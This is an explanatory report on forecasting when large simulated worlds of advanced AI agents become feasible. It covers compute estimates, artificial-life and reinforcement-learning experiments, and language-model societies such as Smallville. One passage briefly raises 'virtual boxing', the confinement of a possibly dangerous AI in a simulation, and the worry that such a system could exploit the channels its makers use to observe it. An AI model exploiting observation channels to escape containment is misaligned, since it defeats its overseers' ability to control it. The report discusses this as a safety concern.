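# Forecasting when simulated worlds populated by advanced AI agents become feasible

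## What is being forecast

A multi-agent simulated environment is a computer-run world in which several agents perceive, act and affect one another. An example would be a village of a thousand agents who live together for twenty simulated years. They work, talk, quarrel, remember who cheated them and teach each other what they learn, and each reasons, plans and learns about as well as a person. Hardly anyone has forecast when it will be possible to run such a village. There are many forecasts of related developments, such as human-level AI or the supply of computing power, and much of the work is judging how relevant each one is to the village.

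The nearest experiment so far is probably *Agentopia* (2026), in which Xintao Wang and colleagues ran a fictional community of 100 agents through 10 simulated years, or 1,000 agent-years, against 20,000 for the village. A factor of twenty is not much in computing, but a simulated year in Agentopia contains little detail. According to *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026), which rebuilds the system at small scale, the agents plan by the week and get one slot a day for solo activities, and the same activity may recur from one weekday to the next. They do keep weekly diaries and memory files, and their profiles change once a year, as *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes. Whether this is close enough to living for ten years depends on the purpose.

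### The working parts

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that acts, observes what its action did and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. Most agents in current simulated societies are language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue text. Ordinary computer code, called a harness, assembles the model's input, reads its output, stores what the agent should remember, calls any tools and repeats the cycle. A persona is a written description that makes a language model answer as a particular person. Unlike an agent, it need not act or remember anything. In this report, an advanced agent has broad reasoning, lasting memory, planning and learning, all at or near human level.

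The environment is everything in the world apart from the agents, including places, objects, rules, weather and the clock. It moves forward in time steps. At each step, the agents receive a description of their surroundings and choose what to do, and the environment changes in response. The length of the step can greatly affect how much activity a simulation produces. When Luo divided each simulated day into four six-hour blocks instead of the original single slot, the agents produced 2.72 times as many activity records per week in a ten-week comparison. A "simulated year" therefore doesn't specify how much the agents do or think, and two simulations of equal length can differ enormously in cost.

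Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and inference means running the model after training is over. The agents in the description of the village can "learn" without further training, because the harness saves notes that the model reads back later. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a shift in the field towards learning without further training. This kind of learning is limited by how much text a model can take in at once, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Luo's model accepted 24,576 tokens. One of the three year-long runs stopped at week 51 because its accumulated input had reached that limit, so simulating villagers with twenty years of history will require a better memory system.

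Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Rates of calculation are measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The quantities in this subject range so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

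### Three ways to obtain the inhabitants

The cheapest way to populate the village is to use an existing language model, write a thousand personas for it, and add memory and a harness. Somebody else has already paid for the training, so the date when this becomes feasible depends on the price of inference and on whether the agents stay coherent over long runs. The drawback is that the model's training data already covers markets, marriage and taxes. When such agents settle on a social norm, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether they worked it out among themselves or retrieved it from that data.

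A researcher who minds about that can raise the agents inside the world, where they start with the ability to learn but little knowledge, and learn from experience. (Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, calls a closed world for raising and testing agents a simbox.) The forecaster then has to estimate when a suitable learning method will exist and include the cost of the learning. The philosopher Bradford Saad points out in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that training agents through machine learning is expensive but running them afterwards is comparatively cheap, so high training costs may be less of an obstacle to large populations than they look. This helps a great deal if a thousand agents can be copies of one that has already been raised, but much less if the researcher wants a thousand agents to grow up separately and turn out differently.

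The most demanding approach is to evolve the inhabitants from simple programs that copy themselves with errors, compete, and leave descendants. This belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as reproduction and evolution in software or other artificial media. To arrive at a village of reasoning agents, the process would need to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. It would require enough computation to simulate every ancestor of the villagers as well as the villagers themselves. Opinions differ on whether the method is promising for AI at all, and Saad cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the pessimistic case.

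There are at least three dates to forecast. Ready-made agents presumably come first and evolved ones last, since evolution has to produce what the other methods start with. The name of a research field is a poor guide to which date someone has in mind. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenLife* that artificial life has mostly kept to simple, bounded worlds whose rules and resource flows the researchers fix in advance. Their own contribution to the field uses ready-made language models, so nothing in it had to evolve from scratch. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, gave each a monthly budget that worked as a metabolism, and counted an agent as dead once it exhausted its budget.

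### What "feasible" leaves open

"Feasible" here means possible at a stated scale, duration, cost and agent quality, because a forecast that leaves these out cannot be right or wrong.

The number of agents is harder to specify than it looks. The simulations that van Duijn and colleagues survey run from 25 agents to a million. The largest, a social media simulator called OASIS, leaves some agents inactive at any given time, and some actions involve no call to a language model, so its million accounts may involve less thinking than a few thousand busy villagers. It is also unclear what counts as one agent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it counts such systems by the relationships they occupy rather than by their hardware. For the village,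 the natural unit is a continuing character with its own memories and place among the others.

How capable each agent must be is harder to pin down, because capability comes in degrees and has several dimensions. Shiller offers one way to make it observable, defining a digital mind by five traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to navigate an open-ended environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence or flexibility. A system need not have them all. For some of his analyses, he scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores, squares the sum and divides by 225, so the maximum is 1. A total of 10 then counts as roughly twice as "minded" as a total of 7 (100/225 against 49/225). He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. The exact formula is a subjective choice, but it illustrates that raising the threshold from 7 to 10 is a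 large change, and two forecasters who both say "advanced agents" could easily differ by that much.

Past experiments fall furthest short on the twenty-year duration. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared its platform with two well-known predecessors. Smallville, the 25-agent town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, ran for between one and seven simulated days. Project Sid, which put agents into the game Minecraft, ran for four hours of real time. The *Emergence World* worlds ran for fifteen days of real time. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (November 2026) reported on repeated worlds of 50 agents, with about 700 simulated hours in all, or roughly a month. Agentopia's decade is an outlier, in large part because of its coarse time steps.

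A long simulation also has to run much faster than real time. The clock in Emergence World follows New York time, and at that pace a twenty-year simulation of a village started today would finish in 2046. Adding machines lets a researcher run more agents in parallel, but the years still have to be simulated in order, so the agents themselves must think fast enough to get through each simulated day in much less than a day.

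The worlds vary just as widely in richness. Luo's five agents shared one apartment. Akkil and colleagues gave their agents more than 40 locations, over 120 tools (many of which work only in certain places), live weather and news, and a town hall where votes change the rules. A richer world gives the agents more to learn and more text to process at every step.

Luo's experiment allows a rough estimate of how much computing the village would need. On a single consumer graphics card, five agents took 33 to 40 hours to get through a simulated year. If computing time grew in proportion to the size of the simulation, which Luo did not test, the village would take one card 15 to 18 years. A thousand cards, one per villager, would finish in about a week. By that estimate the village is feasible now, but Luo's agents were not advanced. They ran on a small model of 8 billion parameters (the internal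 numbers set during training), and a tenth of their activity records were missing at least one response. In the solo activities that Luo checked for repetition, between 14 and 18 percent of the entries duplicated another word for word. Most of the disagreement about dates is over how much more compute and invention it would take to get from these agents to the villagers first described.

The last consideration is how faithful the simulation must be to what it models. A game needs characters who seem alive to a player. An economist studying how people respond to a tax needs agents who respond as people would, and a very clever agent may be worse at this than a dull one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe large social simulations as a trade-off between available compute, total running time, number of agents and accuracy of individual behaviour.

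### Adding up the cost

The quantities above fit into one identity:

total compute = (agents × simulated seconds × compute per agent-second) + compute for the environment

The model for this forecast is a footnote in Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the paper that set out the modern argument that we might be simulated ourselves. To estimate the computation needed to simulate the entire mental history of humankind, Bostrom multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, by 30 million seconds a year, by 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. He gave the product as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The correct product is about ten times larger, but his argument would still hold if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude, as he notes.

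For the village, a thousand agents times twenty years times about 30 million seconds per year is 6 × 10^11 agent-seconds. With Bostrom's range for the brain, the total is 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^28 operations. The three orders of magnitude of uncertainty all come from compute per agent-second, because the other terms are choices about what to simulate. Brain-based estimates and language-model experiments also differ on this term. A brain works continuously, but a language-model agent uses compute only when the harness calls the model. That may happen only a few times per simulated day, so the average compute per agent-second can be very small. It is an open question whether an agent that calls the model so rarely can still be advanced.

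Bostrom expected the environment to need little compute compared with the minds. It needs only enough detail that the inhabitants notice nothing wrong in their everyday lives. The inside of the Earth can stay empty, and the simulator can fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks. He allowed that simulated computers might be an exception, eventually needing more compute than simulated brains. Language-model worlds have added another exception. In Luo's version of Agentopia, the language model that drives the agents also serves as a "God model", which evaluates how each week's events affected the agents' health and condenses their memories. That part of the environment therefore takes as much compute per token as the minds do.

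The identity gives the compute needed for one run of one world. It excludes the compute for training a ready-made model, which the developer has usually already spent. If agents learn during the run, the learning raises the compute per agent-second. If agents are evolved, the number of agents and the number of seconds must include all earlier generations. Finding out whether an outcome was typical or a fluke requires running the same world several times, which multiplies the compute.

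### Saad's threshold

Saad gives the most usable published definition. He defines a large-scale social simulation as one that models at least tens of thousands of minds, some cognitive processing within each, and interactions between them. The village of a thousand has at most a tenth of the minds this requires, but its agents are far more capable than they need to be, since "some cognitive processing" could be very simple. In 2023 Saad thought rudimentary versions were already feasible, because one could scale up a strategy game with hundreds of interacting units and give each unit a crude imitation of thought. A forecast about simulations that meet his definition may therefore come true long before anything like the village exists.

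Saad sorts these simulations by the technology that runs them, their computational complexity, their purpose, and whether they contain conscious minds. A program can model a mind, as a weather program models a storm, without having any conscious experience. Saad thinks large simulations that model minds are clearly feasible, but that it is unclear whether large simulations containing conscious minds are. He gives the two quite different probabilities, so a forecast date for one does not apply to the other.

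### Who wants a date

Social scientists have the most immediate use for a simulated world. Experiments on real societies are expensive, hard to organise and hard to repeat, and *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated populations as a replacement that researchers can scale up and rerun. Its platform has been used to study polarisation, universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. Van Duijn and colleagues are more cautious and would treat such results as hypotheses to check in the field. Both approaches require repeated runs with many agents that behave realistically, but those agents often don't need human-level intelligence.

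Another use of simulated worlds is testing AI systems. Akkil and colleagues argue that tests lasting minutes or hours miss problems that build up when many agents work alongside each other for weeks or months, and a simulated society is a place to look for those problems. Saad discusses a more drastic use called virtual boxing, in which a possibly dangerous system is confined to a simulated world until its makers know whether it is safe to release. One worry is that a sufficiently capable system could exploit the channels through which its makers observe it. For testing, the simulated agents have to be as capable as the systems under test, so the date when such worlds become feasible changes as the most advanced AI systems improve.

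Entertainment has the loosest requirements, because a game can succeed even if its characters forget most of what happens to them. *AIvilization v0* (2026) notes that language-model agents already share persistent worlds with human users.

The remaining reason is concern for the agents themselves. If some of them could suffer, or have interests that deserve respect, then a village of a thousand agents could contain up to a thousand possible victims, and its owner could copy it as often as the hardware allows. Shiller counts digital minds for this reason, including "simulants", which live mainly inside simulated worlds. He relies on outward traits because nobody can yet say which systems have experiences. Saad takes seriously the possibility that people will run conscious simulations on a large scale without believing they are conscious. For anyone with that worry, the important date is when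 rules about such worlds should be in place, which is before the village starts running.

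## Experiments that evolve or train agents from scratch

If the inhabitants of the simulated village start out knowing nothing, the customs they develop cannot have come from a language model's training data. Researchers have been trying to produce such inhabitants since at least the early 1990s, mainly with two methods. In artificial life, agents are selected through birth and death. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts agents to earn more of a numerical reward. Both methods now run far more agents, or run them far faster, than they used to. A forecaster needs to know whether the agents have also become much more capable.

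### How an artificial-life experiment works

The experimenter starts with a population of agents that carry inherited instructions, which may be a short program or the parameters of a small neural network (connected arithmetic units that turn what an agent senses into an action). The agents need something scarce, such as food, space or processor time. An agent that gathers enough of it copies itself, sometimes with small errors that its offspring inherit and pass on. Agents whose inherited differences help them reproduce leave more descendants. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* lists the essential requirements for evolution as replication, heritable variation and this difference in reproductive success, called differential fitness.

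In a pure artificial-life experiment, the only test of an agent is whether it leaves descendants, whereas an engineer who evolves bridge designs scores each one and breeds from the best. The biologist Thomas Ray thought it essential to leave out such scoring, because creatures that evolve freely find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would have thought to reward. The drawback is that the experimenter can't select for intelligence directly. If simple foragers leave more descendants than intelligent ones, they will take over the population.

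### Tierra and Avida

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system whose organisms are computer programs. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed one copy in a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. Processor time served as energy, and memory served as living space. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper killed old or defective programs to make room.

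Ray put much of the design work into the programming language. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so evolution has few working variants to select from. Ray's language had only 32 instructions, and a program located other code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, much as molecules bind to others with a matching shape.

The pattern matching also let one program use another's code. Parasites evolved that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They were typically 45 instructions long. Hosts evolved immunity, and hyper-parasites evolved that used the parasites' processor time to reproduce themselves. Some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded the groups. Ray concluded that he had produced open-ended evolution.

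About a decade later, Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, checked whether Tierra's programs grew more complex over time. He measured how much of a program its behaviour depends on, which for a program of fixed length comes to:

complexity = length − log₃₂(number of programs of that length that behave the same way)

The base is 32 because each position can hold any of 32 instructions. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions can be replaced by any others without changing what it does, then 32^20 programs behave identically and the complexity is 60.

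Standish followed a run of 6 billion executed instructions and sorted the programs into 26 types by how they behaved in pairwise contests. The maximum program length grew from 80 instructions to 526, but the programs did not become more complex. In his table, the original 80-instruction program has the highest complexity score, about 70, and the last type to appear scores 26. He noted that the run was not especially long and that real complexity might take longer to build up.

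Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, a system of self-copying programs, in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that a program earns extra processor time by performing calculations such as adding two numbers, which lets it reproduce faster. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a typical run, which starts with one program of 100 instructions. About 15 of these do the copying and the rest do nothing. The program's descendants spread over a grid of 60 by 60 cells, which limits the population to 3,600. Each new program goes into a neighbouring cell and replaces the occupant. The run lasts about 10,000 generations.

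The bonus is partly an external score, since the researcher chooses which calculations earn it. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that populations given such bonuses often evolved complex logic functions, which require many instructions to work together. The programs built these from simpler functions that had evolved earlier, provided that the simpler functions also brought an advantage, though no particular intermediate step was essential.

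But once the programs can do every task on the researcher's list, there are no more rewards to earn. Standish wrote that both systems produce a rich variety of organisms but "ultimately peter out". The usual explanation was that the programs quickly exhausted the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. A researcher can keep adding tasks, but then much of the novelty comes from the researcher.

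### Sixty thousand agents on one chip

If evolution stops because the environment is simple, a larger and richer one should help. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Two earlier projects they use for comparison had at most 128 and 256 agents.

The world is a grid of land and water, with more than a million cells at the largest size. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses up some water and energy. An agent needs spare biomass to have a child. When it dies, its biomass returns to the ground, so the total amount of biomass stays constant. Agents grow frailer with age. They can also kill any agent in the three-by-three patch in front of them and eat what is left.

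Each agent has its own neural network, with about 22,000 parameters in the main experiments. The network has no memory, so the agent reacts only to what it senses at that moment. It can sense its own condition and the resources in its cell. Depending on the experiment, it may also have a compass and a view of the surrounding seven-by-seven patch. It can rest, turn, step forward, attack, eat or reproduce. A child inherits its parent's parameters with small random changes, and these stay fixed during its lifetime. Runs normally lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first. On a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip, the largest worlds ran at 40 to 55 steps per second and took 10 to 14 hours.

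The clearest result comes from a world with sea along a beach. Agents without a compass sometimes wandered inland, failed to find their way back to water and died there. Their bodies carried biomass out of the sea, until too little was left to feed the population. With a compass, some populations evolved agents that walked inland to feed on the remains and then returned to drink. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. They ran each condition four times:

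| Cells per side | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

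Mining evolved less reliably when the same total area and number of starting agents were split into many small worlds, so the advantage of a big world is not only that it contains more chances for a lucky mutation. Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 runs at 512 cells per side with 16 runs at 256 and 64 runs at 128. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle ones, but was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. The researchers suggest that successful mutants take longer to spread across a large world, so more variety survives. Large worlds also worked with a wider range of agent designs. Agents with the smallest networks tested always died out at 256 cells per side but mined consistently at 512.

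In an all-ocean world, agents with vision moved less and ate more than agents without it. They rarely attacked, but killed about three victims for every four attacks. The largest world supported about 63,000 agents with vision on average, compared with 23,000 without it. This larger population was more secure than those in small worlds, but its individual agents were no more skilled. In a world with 128 cells per side and only about 1,100 agents, the agents averaged 0.78 kills per attack, compared with 0.73 in the largest world, and spent a slightly larger share of their actions eating.

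The study mainly reports mining, foraging and predation. The agents had no memory and no actions for signalling, building or giving, so conversation and trade could not have evolved at any scale. Enlarging the agents' view from seven-by-seven to nine-by-nine brought little further improvement, perhaps because an agent without memory can make little use of distant details.

### Searching for better rules

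A researcher can look for a world with more promising rules instead of enlarging an existing one. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a program to do this in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. One of their test beds was a family of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The best-known member of the family is John Conway's Game of Life. The program scored all 262,144 possible rule sets in the family.

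The scoring uses CLIP, an AI model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar-looking images get similar lists. The program compares the image at each of a series of moments with the earlier image most like it, and a world scores well if the two tend to look different. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 percent. The researchers left out the flocking simulation Boids and Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in them. They hope the method will one day find worlds that develop from simple cells to "an artificial alien civilization", but they give no date.

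Self-replication is much easier to find. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, searched the same 262,144 rule sets in 8.7 hours on one workstation and found patterns that multiply in 7.69 percent of them. An estimated 1.56 percent passed a stricter test, in which deleting single cells from the pattern usually stopped it from copying. Self-replication can also arise among random programs. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), 32-byte programs began copying themselves through random mutations and chance encounters, and evolved the ability to solve mathematical problems at the same time. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) reports self-replicating programs that settled into cooperation when they had to earn their energy by solving tasks together. Starting evolution therefore takes little compute, but natural evolution is estimated to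 have used an enormous amount to get from the first self-replicators to human brains.

A language model can speed up evolution by proposing better mutations. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used one to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the model rewrote programs to find one that would beat all the previous champions. After one round, the evolved programs between them defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, though any one of them beat only about 28 percent. Over more rounds, individual programs became better at handling a wide range of opponents.

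Programs from independent runs also converged on similar behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Convergence may help programs win Core War, but open-ended evolution has to keep producing new strategies. The method's design also tends to slow change, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. Using a language model gives up some of the independence that made evolution attractive, since the model has already learned a good deal about how people write programs.

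### Training agents on rewards

Reinforcement learning changes an agent during training, rather than over generations. The agent's neural network receives an observation and assigns a probability to each possible action. The agent acts and sometimes receives a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share the world, so when one improves, the problem changes for the others. In self-play, agents train against copies of themselves, so their opponents are always about as skilled as they are.

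*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the famous example, a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders scored a point when all were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' score was the reverse. Neither side got a reward for touching the objects. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent.

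At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were moving the ramps away and locking them in place. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

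The standard network had 1.6 million parameters and needed 31.7 billion time steps of play over 34 hours of training to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps away. With much smaller batches of experience, it never reached that stage.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether six rounds of increasingly clever play had taught the agents skills they could use outside hide-and-seek, such as navigation, construction and remembering that hidden objects still exist. On several of the tests, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster or did better than beginners, but the differences were "not drastic". The researchers took this to mean that much of what the agents had learned was too closely tied to the game to reuse easily.

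### How fast simulators run now

Simulators have become far faster since then, partly because the whole world can now run on the same graphics chip as the agents. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator of ship traffic, reaches 124.2 million vessel steps per second on one H100, where each step moves one ship forward by one tick of the simulation's clock. At that rate, a single chip could run 31.7 billion steps in a little over four minutes.

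That speed was measured with ships replaying recorded actions, so no agent was making decisions. A more demanding test, in which the simulator also produced the full observations and checked for collisions, ran at 1.28 million steps per second. Learning slows a simulator much more. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a competitive team game, ran at 29,878 game steps per second while agents with memory trained on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 31.7 billion steps would take about twelve days. The worlds differ too much to compare directly, but the gap shows that a simulator's top speed is a poor guide to how quickly agents can be trained in it.

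Simulations also slow down with more agents per world or more realistic physics. In *IR-SIM* (2026), a simulator of robot navigation, throughput fell from 2.05 million agent steps per second with 10 agents in each world to 0.91 million with 100. *GzDRL* (2026), which simulates drones in more detail, ran at 35,500 steps per second with two drones per environment and 3,200 with twenty.

### Measuring open-ended evolution

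The village's inhabitants would have to keep evolving long after they had mastered finding food, so a forecaster would want to know whether any artificial world can sustain that. Researchers don't agree on how to tell. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) explains that even "novelty" is ambiguous and depends on the context. Failure is easier to identify. A system has failed if the population stops changing, nothing new appears, complexity and the variety of the ecosystem stop growing, or there are no major transitions (such as the step from single cells to bodies).

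*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reviews several ways to measure open-endedness. The oldest in wide use, introduced by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard in 1996, tracks evolutionary activity. They reasoned that inherited features that persist and spread are probably useful, so an open-ended system should keep producing new features that last. A later set of measures, the MODES toolbox, covers several signs of open-endedness separately. Other researchers use data compression, since simple, repetitive patterns compress well. According to the paper, most artificial systems plateau in complexity.

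Each approach leaves something out. Television static produces new images many times a second, but nobody would call that evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, 2019) treats separating interesting novelty from uninteresting novelty as a problem in its own right. The CLIP score is one attempt to solve it, using a model whose sense of similarity is close to a human's. But the score measures only visual novelty, so it may miss the invention of money if villagers using money look the same as villagers exchanging shells.

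Measures of complexity depend on how the experimenter describes what an organism does. Standish acknowledged that his results would change if he defined behaviour differently. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), there are two main suites of metrics, and some of the metrics make sense only in Avida.

Even for the much simpler property of self-replication, estimates of how common it is depend on how thoroughly people search. When Yin searched a smaller family of cellular automata with more starting patterns and longer runs, 33.2 percent of the rules appeared to support self-replication. When he matched the effort to his main search, the figure was 4.79 percent.

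A deeper objection, which Kumar and colleagues mention in their work on CLIP, is that open-endedness may be impossible to quantify by definition. A finite run can also show only that novelty has dried up, not that it never will. For the village, it would be more useful to measure whether evolved agents gradually get better at a broad set of tasks that nobody selected them for. The hide-and-seek experiment included a small test of that kind, but there is no common test for comparing Tierra's parasites, the Harvard foragers and OpenAI's hiders.

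### Has ability kept pace?

Tierra's memory had room for 750 copies of its ancestor, and the Harvard world held more than 60,000 agents, but general ability has not grown nearly as much. The Harvard agents' networks have about one-seventieth as many parameters as those of the 2019 hide-and-seek agents, and they have no memory. Parasitism and cheating had already evolved in Tierra in 1991, and mining a beach does not seem to take more intelligence.

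These experiments have also used very little compute per agent-second. A network of 22,000 parameters needs roughly 45,000 FLOP per decision, at one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Running 63,000 agents for 1.7 million steps, the length of the largest runs with vision, would therefore take about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. The low estimate for the village, using Bostrom's figures for the brain, was 6 × 10^25 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude more. So nobody has yet tested how large populations of large networks evolve.

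*Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) argues that artificial life has lacked the right tools, and that scaling up physically realistic worlds may do for it what more compute did for AI. Its simulator handles up to 500,000 particles on one graphics chip, and its running time grows linearly with their number. It can already evolve swimming creatures, but it doesn't yet include births, deaths and interactions within a larger ecosystem. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) instead takes the long difficulty of producing open-ended evolution as a sign of profound blind spots in our understanding of how nature does it.

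This disagreement matters a great deal for dates, because a forecaster can estimate when enough compute will be available but can't use hardware trends to predict when someone will have a missing idea. The Harvard results give some support to the view that scale is enough, since larger worlds produced mining more reliably and their populations survived. But when agents had a compass, mining also emerged in half of the smallest worlds. A convincing case for scale would have to show that behaviour keeps getting more sophisticated as the world grows, and so far there is little evidence of that. The simulated societies whose members can hold a conversation or plan a party use language models, which learned to do these things from human writing before the simulation began.

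## Experiments with societies of language-model agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built the inhabitants of Smallville, the 25-agent town mentioned earlier, from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and a harness that supplied memories and plans. They did not have to evolve or train the agents. Many later simulated societies vary this design with more agents, longer runs or a richer world, but improving one of these has usually meant giving up another.

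### How a Smallville agent gets through the day

A language model alone simulates a townsperson poorly. It keeps no memory between calls, and the full record of even a short simulated life was too long to fit in GPT-3.5-turbo's context window. Given only the time and a description of a student called Klaus, the model would have him eat lunch at noon, then again at 12:30 and 1:00. The harness addresses these problems in several steps.

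Each agent begins as a paragraph the researchers wrote about its job and relationships. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his wife and son, and knows some of his neighbours. The program splits the paragraph into separate statements and stores them as John's first memories. From then on, everything he perceives goes into the same list, called the memory stream. At each time step, the game server works out which people and objects John can see and adds a sentence about each, such as "the refrigerator is empty". Every entry records when it was created and when the agent last used it.

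Before each decision, the harness chooses which memories to show the model. It gives every entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). To measure relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checks how closely the two lists match. It rescales all three quantities to between 0 and 1 and adds them. It then puts the highest-scoring memories into the model's input until there is no more room.

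At that rate, the recency score halves in a little under six days and is near zero after a year. In a twenty-year village, retrieval of an old memory that the agent had not recalled lately would depend only on its importance and relevance. That might work, but Smallville's two-day run was too short to test it.

An agent that can only look up events is bad at drawing conclusions from them. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, without reflection, which of his acquaintances he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dorm whom he often passed but hardly knew. The harness therefore makes the agents reflect. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the agent's 100 latest memories and proposes three questions it could answer from them. The harness retrieves memories relevant to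 each question, and the model draws general conclusions, citing the memories that support each one. The conclusions join the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Each agent follows a daily plan so that it doesn't repeat activities, such as eating lunch three times. The model drafts each day in five to eight parts, using the agent's description and a summary of the day before. It then divides the parts into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. During the day, the harness prompts the model with what the agent has just noticed, and the model chooses whether the agent should carry on or react. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment.

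Carrying out an agent's intention takes further model calls. The harness works down from buildings to rooms to objects, prompting the model at each level to choose where the agent would go. When an agent uses an object, the model generates the object's new state, such as a coffee machine changing from "off" to "brewing coffee". In a conversation, the model writes each agent's lines in turn, using that agent's memories of the other, until one of them ends the conversation.

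### Two days in Smallville

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the design by interviewing the agents after a two-day run, with some of their memories switched off. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were. On a rating scale similar to the one for chess players, the full design scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without any access to the memory stream. Crowdworkers who had watched an agent's life and answered in its voice scored 23.0, though the researchers did not intend them to represent the best human performance. The ranking suggests that memory, planning and reflection each make the agents more believable, but believable agents, which Park and colleagues compare to Disney characters, are not necessarily very capable.

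The researchers gave two of the town's 25 agents initial plans. Isabella, who works at the café, intended to hold a Valentine's Day party, and Sam intended to run for mayor. Two days later, 13 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers checked the memory streams and found that all of them had actually been told. The share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 17 to 74 percent.

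Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from others turned up. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and the other four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

Some of the mistakes came from what the model had learned in training. One agent described her neighbour Adam Smith, an economist, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Others walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dorm, because the model treated dorm bathrooms as having room for several people.

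Two other problems are more worrying for a long simulation, because they got worse as the agents gained experience. As the agents learned about more places, they chose locations less sensibly, and several started going to the bar for lunch. Isabella also rarely turned down other agents' suggestions for her party, even when they didn't suit her, and she gradually took on their interests. If a character can drift that far in two days, a harness for a twenty-year village would need to let characters change without making them all agreeable and alike.

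### Cities and social networks

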